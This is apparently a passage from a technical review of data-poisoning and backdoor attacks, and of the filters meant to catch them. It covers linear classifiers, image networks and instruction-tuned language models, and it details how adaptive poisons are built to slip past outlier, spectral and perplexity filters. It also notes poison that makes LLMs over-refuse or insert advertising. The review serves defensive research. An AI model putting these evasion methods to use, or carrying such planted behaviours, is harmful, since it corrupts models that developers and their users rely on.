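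Clustering therefore helps the poison evade these filters without making it less harmful. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help the developer much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. The theorem treats the feasible set as fixed. In practice, the set shifts when the poisons move together, but Koh and colleagues expect the shift to favour the attacker. They didn't test a filter that searches for tight groups.

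### Decoy parameters

Koh and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the two points. One, the influence attack, estimates how moving each poison point slightly would change the test loss, moves the point in the most harmful direction, and pulls it back if it has left the feasible set. This method is slow and can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

The other two attacks start from the model the attacker wants the developer to end up with, whose weights are called the decoy parameters. A good decoy makes many errors on the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise a small amount of poison couldn't lead training to it. Koh and colleagues obtained candidate decoys by training on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels.

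Once the decoy is fixed, the attacker no longer has to solve the inner level of the problem. The attacker knows the sum of the clean gradients at the decoy and only has to find feasible poisons whose gradients cancel it. Koh and colleagues call this the KKT attack, after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, which it uses. Their min-max attack extends the step-by-step search of Steinhardt and colleagues. It repeatedly adds the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, but considers only examples with a low loss under the decoy.

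Decoys also help against the loss filter, which discards points that the poisoned model fits badly. The filter's feasible set depends on that model, which the poisons themselves influence. If the attack works, the model will resemble the decoy, so the attacker can get poisons past the filter by requiring in advance that each one has a low loss under the decoy.

### Results on spam and film reviews

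On the Enron spam dataset of 4,137 emails, 3% poison (about 124 emails) raised the test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, 3% poison raised it from 12% to 29%. Both figures are for the filter that worked best against the attack. The same filters had stopped the earlier attacks. A label-flipping attack on Enron added just 2 percentage points to the test error, even when the developer used only the L2 filter.

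| Attack | Enron error | Enron error, test data unknown to attacker | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | Nearly 5 hours |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

Passing the filters took little computing, at least for a linear model, but the poisons had to be built for that purpose. When Koh and colleagues stopped clustering the points in the influence attack, the loss and SVD filters removed many of them, and the error under those filters stayed at or below 11%. Without decoy parameters, the min-max attack reached only 10.0% error against the loss filter. Rounding word counts to whole numbers can also push a poison outside the L2 cutoff. When the influence attack didn't correct for this, it caused a few percentage points less error.

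On Enron, each percentage point of poison added about seven points of error. The effect was this large because of the loss function. If the developer could minimise the number of training errors directly, each poisoned example would count as one error at most, and 3% poison could add only about 3 points to the error on the training data. That minimisation is computationally hard, so developers use convex losses such as the hinge loss, under which a single badly placed example can count as much as many ordinary ones.

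The attacks were weaker on the datasets that Steinhardt and colleagues had certified. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found the same ranking with no filter. The best attacks with 3% poison added less than 4 points of error on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. Suya and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed classes, a linear classifier resists poisoning when the classes lie far apart and vary little, and the attacker can use only a small set of points. Error on clean data predicts vulnerability poorly. When they removed the emails nearest the decision boundary from Enron, the attack still added more than 30 points.

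A comparison of the two papers suggests that poison loses roughly a quarter to a third of its effect when it has to pass the filters. The increase in error falls from over 30 points to about 21 on Enron, and from about 9 to about 7 on Dogfish. The comparison is loose because the experiments were separate. It may also overstate the loss for an attacker who knows exactly which filter is in use, since Koh and colleagues' poisons had to pass all five.

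### When the attacker knows less

Koh and colleagues' attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When they hid the test data, the min-max attack weakened least, as the table above shows. They also changed the strength of the developer's regularisation, the penalty on large weights, without telling the attacker. When the penalty was ten times weaker than the attacker expected, the error caused by the influence attack against the L2 filter fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. Although stronger regularisation limits how much any single example can change the model, it generally increased the damage under the L2 filter, because it leaves the model less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

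When the developer trained with a different algorithm or loss function than the attacker expected, the attacks kept their strength against the other four filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage significantly. Unlike a distance cutoff, which depends only on where the data lie, the loss filter also depends on the details of training, so an attacker who guesses those details wrongly can misjudge which poisons will pass. Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers leave a wider margin, which would mean giving up some strength.

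### How much poison a target model requires

The decoy method raises a further question: how much poison it takes to reach a given model at all. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a model poisoning reachable if some set of poisons of a given size makes the gradients of the clean data and the poisons cancel there. Let w be the weights of the target model, g_c the average gradient of the clean examples at w, and g_p the average gradient of the poisons. The condition is

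g_c + ε g_p = 0

where ε is again the amount of poison relative to the clean data.

For logistic regression, this leads to a minimum. Multiply both sides by w, and let t = y w·x for a single poison. The poison then contributes −t / (1 + eᵗ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, and this is never below about −0.278, wherever the attacker places the poison. If the clean data contribute c = w·g_c, and c is positive, the attacker needs

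ε ≥ c / 0.278 ≈ 3.6c

With c = 0.05, for instance, the attacker needs poison equal to at least 18% of the clean data. By this measure, the most efficient poison has t ≈ 1.28, which means the target model would classify it correctly with about 78% confidence. Raising t further reduces the poison's contribution.

Least-squares regression has no such minimum if the attacker can place poisons anywhere. A single point's pull on the model grows without limit as the point moves away from the clean data, so any amount of poison can produce any target model. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, attacks with fewer poisons placed them farther from the clean data. A filter that limits distance would therefore force the attacker to use more poisons. More generally, restricting the poisons to a feasible set can raise the amount needed to reach a given model but cannot lower it.

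A developer can't use the threshold to judge how much poison is safe, because it is the amount needed to reach one exact set of weights, and the attacker only needs a model that is bad enough. Lu and colleagues chose target weights that cut the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by 71 percentage points. Reaching them exactly required poison equal to about 115% of the clean data. But their attack, a refinement of the KKT attack called gradient cancelling, cut accuracy by 23 points with 3% poison and by 64 points with 10%. Halving all the target weights leaves every prediction the same and only makes the model less confident. It also roughly halved the threshold, and 3% poison then cut accuracy by 44 points.

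Lu and colleagues also tested less extreme poison. They clipped the poisoned images' pixel values to the range found in clean images, then applied SEVER, the filter that removes examples with outlying gradients. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points with 3% poison.

| Model | Unclipped, no filter | Clipped, no filter | Unclipped, after SEVER | Clipped, after SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
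| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer neural network | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional neural network | 9.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Clipping reduced the attack's potency by 40% to 50%. SEVER then removed only a small part of the remaining effect, compared with around 45% of the unclipped poison's effect. The unclipped poison still did more harm after filtering on all three models, so an attacker who faced only SEVER would have done better not to clip. If the developer also rejected impossible pixel values, clipping would be the better choice. Lu and colleagues didn't design either version to pass SEVER, so a fully adaptive attack might keep more of its effect.

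### From linear classifiers to large models

Some developers still train linear classifiers on top of a large model. Suya and colleagues point out that Amazon's SageMaker service offers linear models for images that use features from a pretrained network. If the network stays fixed, the same mathematics applies, with embeddings in place of raw features. But the attacker's task may be harder, because each poison has to be a real image or text. Koh and colleagues let the Dogfish poisons take any feature values, including some that perhaps no picture would produce.

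The certificate works because the filter and the classifier use the same features, so a limit on a poison's position also limits the loss it can cause. Fine-tuning usually changes the features. When it does, a poison that lay close to clean data in the original embedding space may still have a large effect on the new model, so a distance cutoff in that space gives no comparable guarantee.

The proofs also need convexity, which ensures that training has a single best solution and that the attacker can predict it. Neural networks lack this property, and Koh and colleagues note that a poison that works for one random starting point of the network might fail for another. The attacker still needs at least as much poison as Lu and colleagues' threshold, but that amount no longer guarantees that the attacker can reach the target. Aiming at a chosen bad model still works in practice. In Lu and colleagues'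 tests with 3% poison and no filter, gradient cancelling cut the accuracy of an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 percentage points from 95%, compared with about 6 points for earlier attacks.

All of these results concern indiscriminate harm, a rise in the average error over ordinary inputs. A certificate for average error doesn't rule out a backdoor, since ordinary test data don't contain the trigger. A classifier could meet the 7% limit on MNIST-1-7 and still misclassify every image that carries a particular mark. Raising the average error is also hard, because it requires changing predictions across much of the data. Koh and colleagues contrast it with targeted attacks, where 50 poisons might be enough to change the prediction for a single input. Most of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier target one behaviour or one topic, so they may work within a much smaller feasible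 set than the attacks on Enron and IMDB needed.

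## Filters that look for outliers in a model's internal representations

Fine-tuning changes a model's features, so a developer can train a trial model on the unfiltered data, poison included, and look for outliers in its representations of the examples instead of in a fixed embedding. An example's representation is the set of activations, or numbers, that one of the model's layers produces for it. The developer then discards the trial model and the suspicious examples and trains a new model on the remaining data.

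These filters rely on poisoned and clean examples with the same label occupying different parts of the representation space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, named this the latent separability assumption and found that it held for a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed attacks for which it did not hold. Research on both the attacks and the filters has mostly concerned backdoors in small image classifiers.

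### Two clusters or one direction

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, observed that a backdoored traffic sign classifier labels both a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit", but for different reasons. On the speed limit sign it detects the features of speed limit signs, and on the stop sign it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the activations of the last hidden layer.

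Activation clustering takes all the examples with one label, reduces each example's activations to a few numbers, and splits the examples into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. The algorithm always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the developer needs a further test for poison. The developer can compare the groups' sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas poison formed a small group of its own. The developer can also use the silhouette score, which measures how well two separate clusters describe the data. In the experiments, the clustering separated poisons from clean examples more than 99% of the time.

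Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, they subtract the average representation from every example and find the top singular direction v, the line along which the examples vary most. The suspicion score of example i is

score = ( (Rᵢ − R̄) · v )²

where Rᵢ is its representation and R̄ is the average for the label. The score is therefore the squared distance from the average, measured along v only.

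Suppose each representation has two numbers, and clean examples vary around (0, 0) with variance 1 in both. Poisons make up 5% of the class and vary in the same way around (11, 0). The gap between the groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 11², or about 5.7, to the variance along the first number. The total variance is therefore 6.7 along the first number and 1 along the second, so v points from the clean examples to the poisons. A typical clean example scores about 1.3 and a typical poison about 110.

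Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the poison share in the class. In the example, this threshold is 120, or a distance of about 11. With a tenth as many poisons, the required distance rises to about 35. If an attacker could reduce the distance to 1 at the original poison share, discarding the top 7.5% of scores would remove only about a fifth of the poisons.

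On CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images marked with a small shape. In their main results, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the model misclassified about as many triggered images as a model trained without poison. Even in a case where 57 of 250 poisoned images passed the filter, the attack success rate was only 2.0%. The same scores calculated on raw pixels did not reveal the poison, so the trial model's training helped expose it by amplifying the trigger.

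Tran and colleagues considered this a barrier for attackers, who would have to keep ordinary training from producing the signature. But the spectral filter missed most of the poisons in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 paper on clean-label poisons. Given 800 images, including 100 poisons, it flagged 135. It found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in the best case.

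### Rescaling the data to find weaker signatures

The top singular direction is useful only if the poison causes the largest variation in the class. Suppose the clean examples in the two-number case had variance 9 along the second number, perhaps because the class contains both light and dark pictures. That exceeds 6.7, so v would point along the second number, where the poisons look ordinary.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) handles this by whitening the data, which rescales it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the 9 shrinks to 1 and the poison's direction stands out again. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean examples, but the developer has only the contaminated dataset. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which limit how far a small share of bad points can shift the results. Its score combines several directions,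 since poisons with different triggers may not all lie along the same one.

Hayase and colleagues tested this filter on attacks that change one pixel. In the harder version, each poisoned image has one of three pixels changed, and the attacker changes all three in test images. The table shows attack success rates after retraining on CIFAR-10. The clustering filter is a simplified version that was told which cluster to remove examples from.

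| Trigger pixels | Poisons | No filter | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 91.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

With 125 one-pixel poisons, the spectral filter discarded clean images and kept the poison, which raised the attack's success rate from 62.7% to 83.4%. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in every setting, including clean-label attacks. All these filters discard 1.5 times as many images as there are poisons, so the developer needs a good estimate of that number. SPECTRE also needs some existing separation between poisoned and clean images to amplify, and none of the attackers had tried to remove that separation.

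### Hiding the separation

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training as well as data. They trained the classifier alongside a second network that learned to distinguish poisoned from clean representations, and penalised the classifier when the second network succeeded. Without this penalty, spectral signatures cut the attack success rate to 1.5% and activation clustering to 1.9%. With it, the success rate was 97.3% against spectral signatures and 96.2% against activation clustering.

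A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data does not control the training objective. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a 2026 paper, tested an attack that used a special training objective to pull poisoned and clean features together. The attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without the paper's defence and 1.9% of the time when the developer trained with it. The paper's explanation is that stealth produced by a training objective transfers poorly to a model trained without that objective.

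Qi and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could hide the separation through the data alone. They proposed two explanations for the separation. A backdoored network may learn a trigger signal strong enough to override everything else in the image, which shifts the representations of all poisons in the same direction. Or it may learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut that ignores the rest of the image, so the poisons' representations need not resemble those of ordinary members of the class.

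The same remedy follows from both explanations. Qi and colleagues put the trigger on images from all classes, gave some of them the target label, and left the others with their correct labels. A network that relies on the trigger alone will misclassify the correctly labelled ones. To fit both groups, the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so the poisons' representations become more like those of ordinary images.

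Correct labels also weaken the backdoor, because they teach the network that the trigger often doesn't affect the label. The backdoor survives because, even when half the triggered images keep their correct labels, a triggered training image still carries the target label about 55% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary image in a ten-class dataset. Qi and colleagues recovered more of the lost effect by using weak or partial triggers in training and the full trigger at test time. The full trigger gives the network a stronger signal than any image that taught it to ignore the trigger. Varying the partial triggers also makes the poisoned images less likely to form a cluster.

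They built two attacks this way. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches. Each attack added 150 mislabelled poisons to the CIFAR-10 training set (0.3%), plus 150 or 300 correctly labelled images with triggers. The comparison attack, Blend, uses the same overlay as Adaptive-Blend without the adaptations. Recall counts only the mislabelled poisons, and the false positive rates are for the two adaptive attacks.

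| Filter | False positive rate | Blend: recall | Blend: success after filtering | Adaptive-Blend: recall | Adaptive-Blend: success after filtering | Adaptive-Patch: recall | Adaptive-Patch: success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.0% | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 4.5% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
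| SPECTRE | 0.5% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

The clearest evidence comes from SPECTRE, which caught nearly all the Blend poisons and almost none of the adaptive ones. The activation clustering row shows little about adaptation, because at this small poison share the filter also missed the ordinary Blend attack. When Qi and colleagues used the poisons' true identities to find the best boundary between poisoned and clean samples, the adaptive poisons were still somewhat separated from the clean samples, but a developer doesn't know which samples are poisoned.

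### What the evasion cost

Adaptive-Blend's success rate was 12.5 percentage points lower than Blend's without a filter, but 63 points higher after SPECTRE. The drop was smaller for the patch attack. In one comparison, Adaptive-Patch succeeded 98.8% of the time, 1.2 points less than the same patches without the correctly labelled images. SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the unadapted poisons and none of the adapted ones.

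Qi and colleagues also kept the 150 mislabelled poisons fixed and varied the number of correctly labelled ones, which traces out the trade between potency and stealth for Adaptive-Blend:

| Correctly labelled images with triggers | Success, no filter | SPECTRE's recall | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
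| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The version of the poison that is most potent without a filter does the least harm after filtering. The backdoor's success rate after filtering peaks at about the point where SPECTRE stops finding any poison, and disguising the poison further only weakens the backdoor. Success rates are sometimes higher after filtering than without a filter because each figure comes from newly trained models. The partial triggers also matter. With the full trigger in training and 150 correctly labelled images, the success rate was only 52.1% before filtering and 32.5% after.

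Adaptive-Blend needs twice as many altered images as Blend. With the same total of 300, Blend would succeed 95.3% of the time without a filter, so Adaptive-Blend's loss of potency would be 19 points instead of 12.5. The attacker also has to keep the number of mislabelled poisons small. At 1,000, the trigger was so common that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway, and the filters began to work again.

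Adapting the poison weakened it more on other datasets. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, adapting the blending attack cut its success rate from 93.1% to 60.8%. On German traffic signs, Adaptive-Patch succeeded only 63.1% of the time before any filtering, and spectral signatures removed 74.4% of its poisons, along with a quarter of the clean data. Spectral signatures also caught more than half the poisons when the developer used a different network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows the general method but can't test the poison on the developer's network would be less sure of the result than one would expect from the CIFAR-10 figures.

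### Filters that intervene in training

Several of the same researchers then proposed a defence in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). Qi, Xie and colleagues argue that the developer's main advantage is being able to train on the data in any way after the attacker has committed to them. They say the older filters waste this advantage by waiting for ordinary training to separate the poison, which gives the attacker partial control over the outcome.

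Their method, confusion training, mixes the suspect data with a small set of trusted images that carry random labels and a large weight. The random labels prevent the network from learning the normal link between an image's content and its label. The trusted images contain no triggers, so the network still learns the link between trigger and target class. The method therefore treats examples as suspicious if the network still predicts their labels correctly. They tested it on 14 attacks, including the adaptive ones from the earlier paper, but those were designed to defeat a different kind of filter.

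*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector to have a low loss on a small set of trusted images and a high loss on the whole suspect dataset. These goals roughly cancel for the clean images in the dataset, because they are so similar to the trusted ones, but nothing offsets the push towards high loss on the poisons. A preliminary round of the same procedure picks out likely poisons, so the main round raises the loss mostly on those.

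Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET had an average recall of 95.8% at a false positive rate of 1.5%. Average recall was 68.2% for SPECTRE and 83.5% for confusion training. The hardest attack was Narcissus, which used 25 correctly labelled images and a trigger optimised to resemble the target class's features. ASSET caught 92% of these images, while confusion training and the spectral filters caught none. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attacked its own detector in a similar way, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog".

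Pan and colleagues also attacked their own filter. The attacker knew the full procedure, the data and the network designs. It trained a copy of the detector and added noise to each poison until the copy gave it a low loss.

| Attack | Original poison, no filter | Adapted poison, no filter | Recall on adapted poison | Adapted poison, after ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 96.5% | 93.1% | 60.6% | 58.3% |
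| Blended (faint overlay) | 94.9% | 83.7% | 98.1% | 8.4% |
| WaNet (warped image) | 99.4% | 41.2% | 65.3% | 11.4% |
| ISSBA (different trigger per image) | 92.6% | 84.1% | 80.6% | 22.5% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 95.6% | 41.4% | 20.3% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 76.7% | 34.2% | 85.4% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 5.5% |

The figures are attack success rates, except in the recall column. On average, adaptation lowered success without a filter from 94% to 65%, because the noise interfered with the triggers. It raised success after filtering from under 3% to 18%. Knowing the filter helped the attacker, but much less than it had helped Qi and colleagues against SPECTRE. BadNets was the exception. Adaptation hardly changed its potency, and the filter caught only 60.6% of its 2,500 poisons, leaving nearly 1,000 in the training set.

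Pan and colleagues could bring every success rate below 4% by training the new model to unlearn the examples that ASSET had flagged. This reduced accuracy on clean images when the filter had also flagged many of them. For the label-consistent attack, where ASSET's false positive rate was 37.3%, accuracy on clean images fell to 71.2%. Keeping the developer's network design secret worked about as well. When the attacker prepared the noise on one network and the developer used another, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time after filtering. Carlini and colleagues would allow a defense to rely on this secret, because a developer can easily change a network design.

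In this test, the attacker optimised the noise against a finished detector, and the developer then trained a new detector on the altered data. The test did not cover a stronger attacker, who would plan for that retraining or combine the noise with correctly labelled triggers.

Newer defences address the attacks of Qi and colleagues more directly. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through the layers of a network and records how near it lies at each one to examples of its predicted class. An image that the trigger moves into a class tends to take a longer path than an image that belonged there from the start. An earlier version of the method failed against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. The revised version uses the labels and gives more weight to the most informative layers. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that were malicious, was above 90%. Its F1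 score, which combines precision with recall, was above 85%, so it caught at least 74% of the malicious inputs.

Mo and colleagues also built stronger attacks, in which the same trigger leads to different target classes depending on the original image. They built these by combining known tricks, not by searching for inputs that TED-LaST misses. The scores measure only detection, so they don't show how much of a backdoor would survive if a developer used the method to clean a training set.

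*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compares a suspect model with CLIP, a pretrained image-text model. The paper tests this defence against an adaptive attacker who knows how it works and hides random parts of the trigger in each poison. Many poisons escaped detection, but most of these had a weak trigger, and the filter caught most of the poisons with a strong one.

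### Side effects and requirements

Separation in the representations is a side effect of how networks usually learn a backdoor, and the attack works without it. Qi and colleagues could therefore suppress it with a few hundred correctly labelled images and keep most of the backdoor's strength. Combining several signals, as TraceGuard does, means the attacker must suppress more side effects, but each may still be easy to remove.

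The model has to learn the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen behaviour from the poison, however, because if clean data taught that link, a model trained only on clean data would already behave that way. A filter that perfectly measured how much each poison contributes to the link would let through only poison that contributes little. The weak triggers that escaped the CLIP-guided filter and the adapted Narcissus poisons that lost three quarters of their potency fit this prediction.

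Real filters measure the link through a proxy, such as a detector's loss. The proxy can be wrong, which is probably why the adapted BadNets poisons stayed strong and still often passed. Many individually weak poisons may also add up to a strong backdoor. The rule is therefore a good guide to choosing between filters, but a developer still has to test the chosen filter against an attacker who knows it.

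### Text and code

The evidence on language data is much thinner. In an early test on a film review classifier, Chen and colleagues added a fixed signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The poisoned reviews formed a clear, separate cluster. Researchers have since applied both older filters to models of program code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes activation clustering for this purpose, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does the same for spectral signatures. In the 2025 paper, every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time when no defence was used, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

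Two of Pan and colleagues' image experiments suggest that the older filters would struggle when a language model is fine-tuned. In one, the developer fine-tuned an existing network instead of training from scratch, and clean and poisoned examples overlapped more. Spectral signatures caught an average of 46.7% of the poisons and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the clean data, while activation clustering caught 30.3% and wrongly flagged 40%. ASSET still caught 97.2% and wrongly flagged only 0.5%.

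Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all examine one class at a time, but an instruction with a free-form response belongs to no class. In the other experiment, Pan and colleagues ran these filters on unlabelled images, treating the whole dataset as one group. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE each found about 1% of the poisons or fewer on average, and activation clustering found 18%. A developer could first sort instructions by task or topic to create something like classes, but poison whose effect is spread thinly over many ordinary examples might still form no group for the filter to find.

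## Perplexity filters and model judges on fine-tuning text

Perplexity filters and model judges can score an instruction and its response without assigning them to a class, so a developer can use them on free-form text, where spectral signatures and similar filters work poorly. How much effect a poison loses when it is built to pass them depends largely on whether the attacker searches for effective tokens or has a language model write ordinary prose.

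### Early text poisons and the loss filter

The simplest text filter searches for suspicious words. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used 50 poisons to tie a behaviour to a chosen phrase. None of the 50 contained the phrase, so even a developer who knew it and searched for it would have found none of the poisons. The poison is even further removed from its effect in a later attack, *Thought-Transfer* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), where patterns planted in written-out reasoning on one subject carried over to unrelated subjects.

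Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, automatically generated poisoned instruction data. One attack made models insert chosen content, and another made them refuse too many requests. They reported that poisoning a small fraction of the data was enough to cause these behaviors and that the poisons were highly stealthy.

Wan and colleagues made a model treat chosen phrases as negative across hundreds of tasks with as few as 100 poisoned examples. They also tested a filter that discards the examples with the highest loss. The loss on a response is the logarithm of its perplexity, so this is a perplexity filter applied only to responses. If a model gives the correct one-word label a probability of 95% and a wrong label 5%, the loss is 0.05 on the correct label and 3.0 on the wrong one, so dirty-label poisons stand out. The developer must measure the loss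 before the model has learned the poison, because training on the poison lowers its loss.

This filter removed many of the poisons while discarding a moderate amount of the training data. But filtering also lowered the model's test accuracy, and Wan and colleagues concluded that it gives only moderate protection. They chose their poisons for influence rather than low loss, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better. The obvious way to pass it would be to label the poisons correctly, but the attacker would then need more of them.

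### Gibberish and fluent poison

Two attacks from 2025 had opposite results against perplexity filters. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to give dataset owners a way to prove that a developer had trained on their data. During pre-training, they taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens and absent from the training data. They chose each poison's tokens so that training on it would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response.

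With poisons making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, ranked the secret responses so high among its predictions that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. But Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise the poisons, which read like strings of unrelated words. A standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality, and the researchers concluded that a perplexity filter would also remove them easily. They give no false positive rate for either filter, though few clean documents look like this.

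They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poisons, which would be remarkably low for such text. The figure is probably a logarithm, in which case the perplexity is about 5,400.

Chaudhari and colleagues had a language model write poisoned answers that responded to ordinary instructions and also recommended an invented shop. These answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean answers in the training set. A filter that discards high-perplexity answers would probably remove a larger share of the clean answers than of the poisoned ones.

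The two attacks differ because their tokens were selected differently. Bouaziz and colleagues searched among about 49,000 possible tokens at each position, considering only their effect on the weights. Few of those tokens would continue a sentence naturally, and the search did not favour the ones that would. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and perplexity is a measure of that probability.

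Model-written text can even score better than human text. Let q be the model that measures perplexity and p the source of the clean text, such as a group of human writers. On average,

log perplexity of clean text = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

log perplexity of the model's own text = H(q)

The entropy, H, measures how unpredictable a source is even to someone who knows its habits perfectly. KL(p‖q) is a penalty that grows as the model's predictions depart from the writers' habits. The model's own text has no such penalty, and its entropy is often low because text generators tend to favour the most likely tokens.

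Chaudhari and colleagues used the same model, Gemma2-27B, to write the poisons and to measure perplexity, so a different scoring model might find a smaller gap between poisoned and clean answers. The clean answers also came from 20 tasks, so part of the gap may reflect the tasks. The result is good evidence that the poison was fluent, but the ratio of nearly two to one may not hold for other filters.

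A developer could also set a minimum perplexity and discard unusually predictable answers. This might catch some model-written poison, but it would also discard clean model-written answers, which are common in fine-tuning data. An attacker could respond by asking the model for less conventional wording, which seems unlikely to weaken the poison much.

### When fluency costs potency

Poison has to contain something that the model doesn't already predict, since otherwise training would change little. In the experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues, the shop's name was never among the clean model's likely next tokens but was often among the poisoned model's. The poisoned answers therefore contained a few tokens that were very improbable under the clean model.

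A perplexity filter can miss an answer that contains a few such tokens. Adding five tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to a 60-token answer with a perplexity of 7.8 raises the perplexity to about 13.5, which is still below the clean average of 14.1. A filter that scored shorter pieces would detect these tokens more easily, but names and web addresses in clean answers also contain improbable tokens.

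Making a poison fluent should therefore weaken it little when ordinary prose can express the behaviour the attacker wants. The fluent poisons of Chaudhari and colleagues were effective even when they contained no fixed phrase. One set made a model place children's poems in the United States 76% of the time, whatever the title, and another made it suggest meat dishes in 46.8% of its recipe summaries. A model trained on clean data almost never did either.

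Making a poison fluent probably weakens it more when ordinary text can't express the behaviour it teaches. For example, no ordinary sentence teaches a model that one string of random tokens should follow another. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't measure how much weaker their poisons would be if they also had to be fluent. They did find that their indirect poisons, which hide the secret, were less effective than putting the secret itself into the training data. But a developer could counter the direct method by stopping the model from repeating its training data word for word.

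Some ways of strengthening fluent poison might also make it easier to notice. When Sun and colleagues repeated the planted term several times in each poison instead of mentioning it once, the average attack success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. A perplexity filter might miss the repetition, because a language model assigns a word a higher probability once it has appeared, but a person or a model judge could well notice it. Sun and colleagues used a second model to pick natural-sounding versions of their poisons, but they tested no filter, so their results don't show whether repetition makes the poison easier to detect.

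Filtering caught Bouaziz and colleagues' poison but not Chaudhari and colleagues', though neither group had optimised its poison for low perplexity. An adaptive test would add fluency to the attacker's objective and measure how much of the poison's effect remained. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) belongs to this more demanding line of work because it presents a text attack meant to evade data-poisoning defences.

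### Bias detectors and general-purpose judges

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried three existing detectors of biased or offensive text. The first measured toxicity and scored both poisoned and clean answers at zero. The second looked for hurtful sentence completions and scored poisoned answers at 0.008 and clean ones at 0.006. The third measured how favourably a text portrays its subject, and rated 32.9% of poisoned answers and 61.4% of clean ones as negative. A filter that discarded negative answers would therefore have removed clean answers at nearly twice the rate of poisoned ones.

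These detectors were built to find insults and prejudice, which an advertisement doesn't contain. The third detector did score the poison very differently from the clean answers, but in the opposite direction from the one a filter would normally act on. A developer who compared one contractor's summaries with everyone else's might notice that the contractor's were unusually positive.

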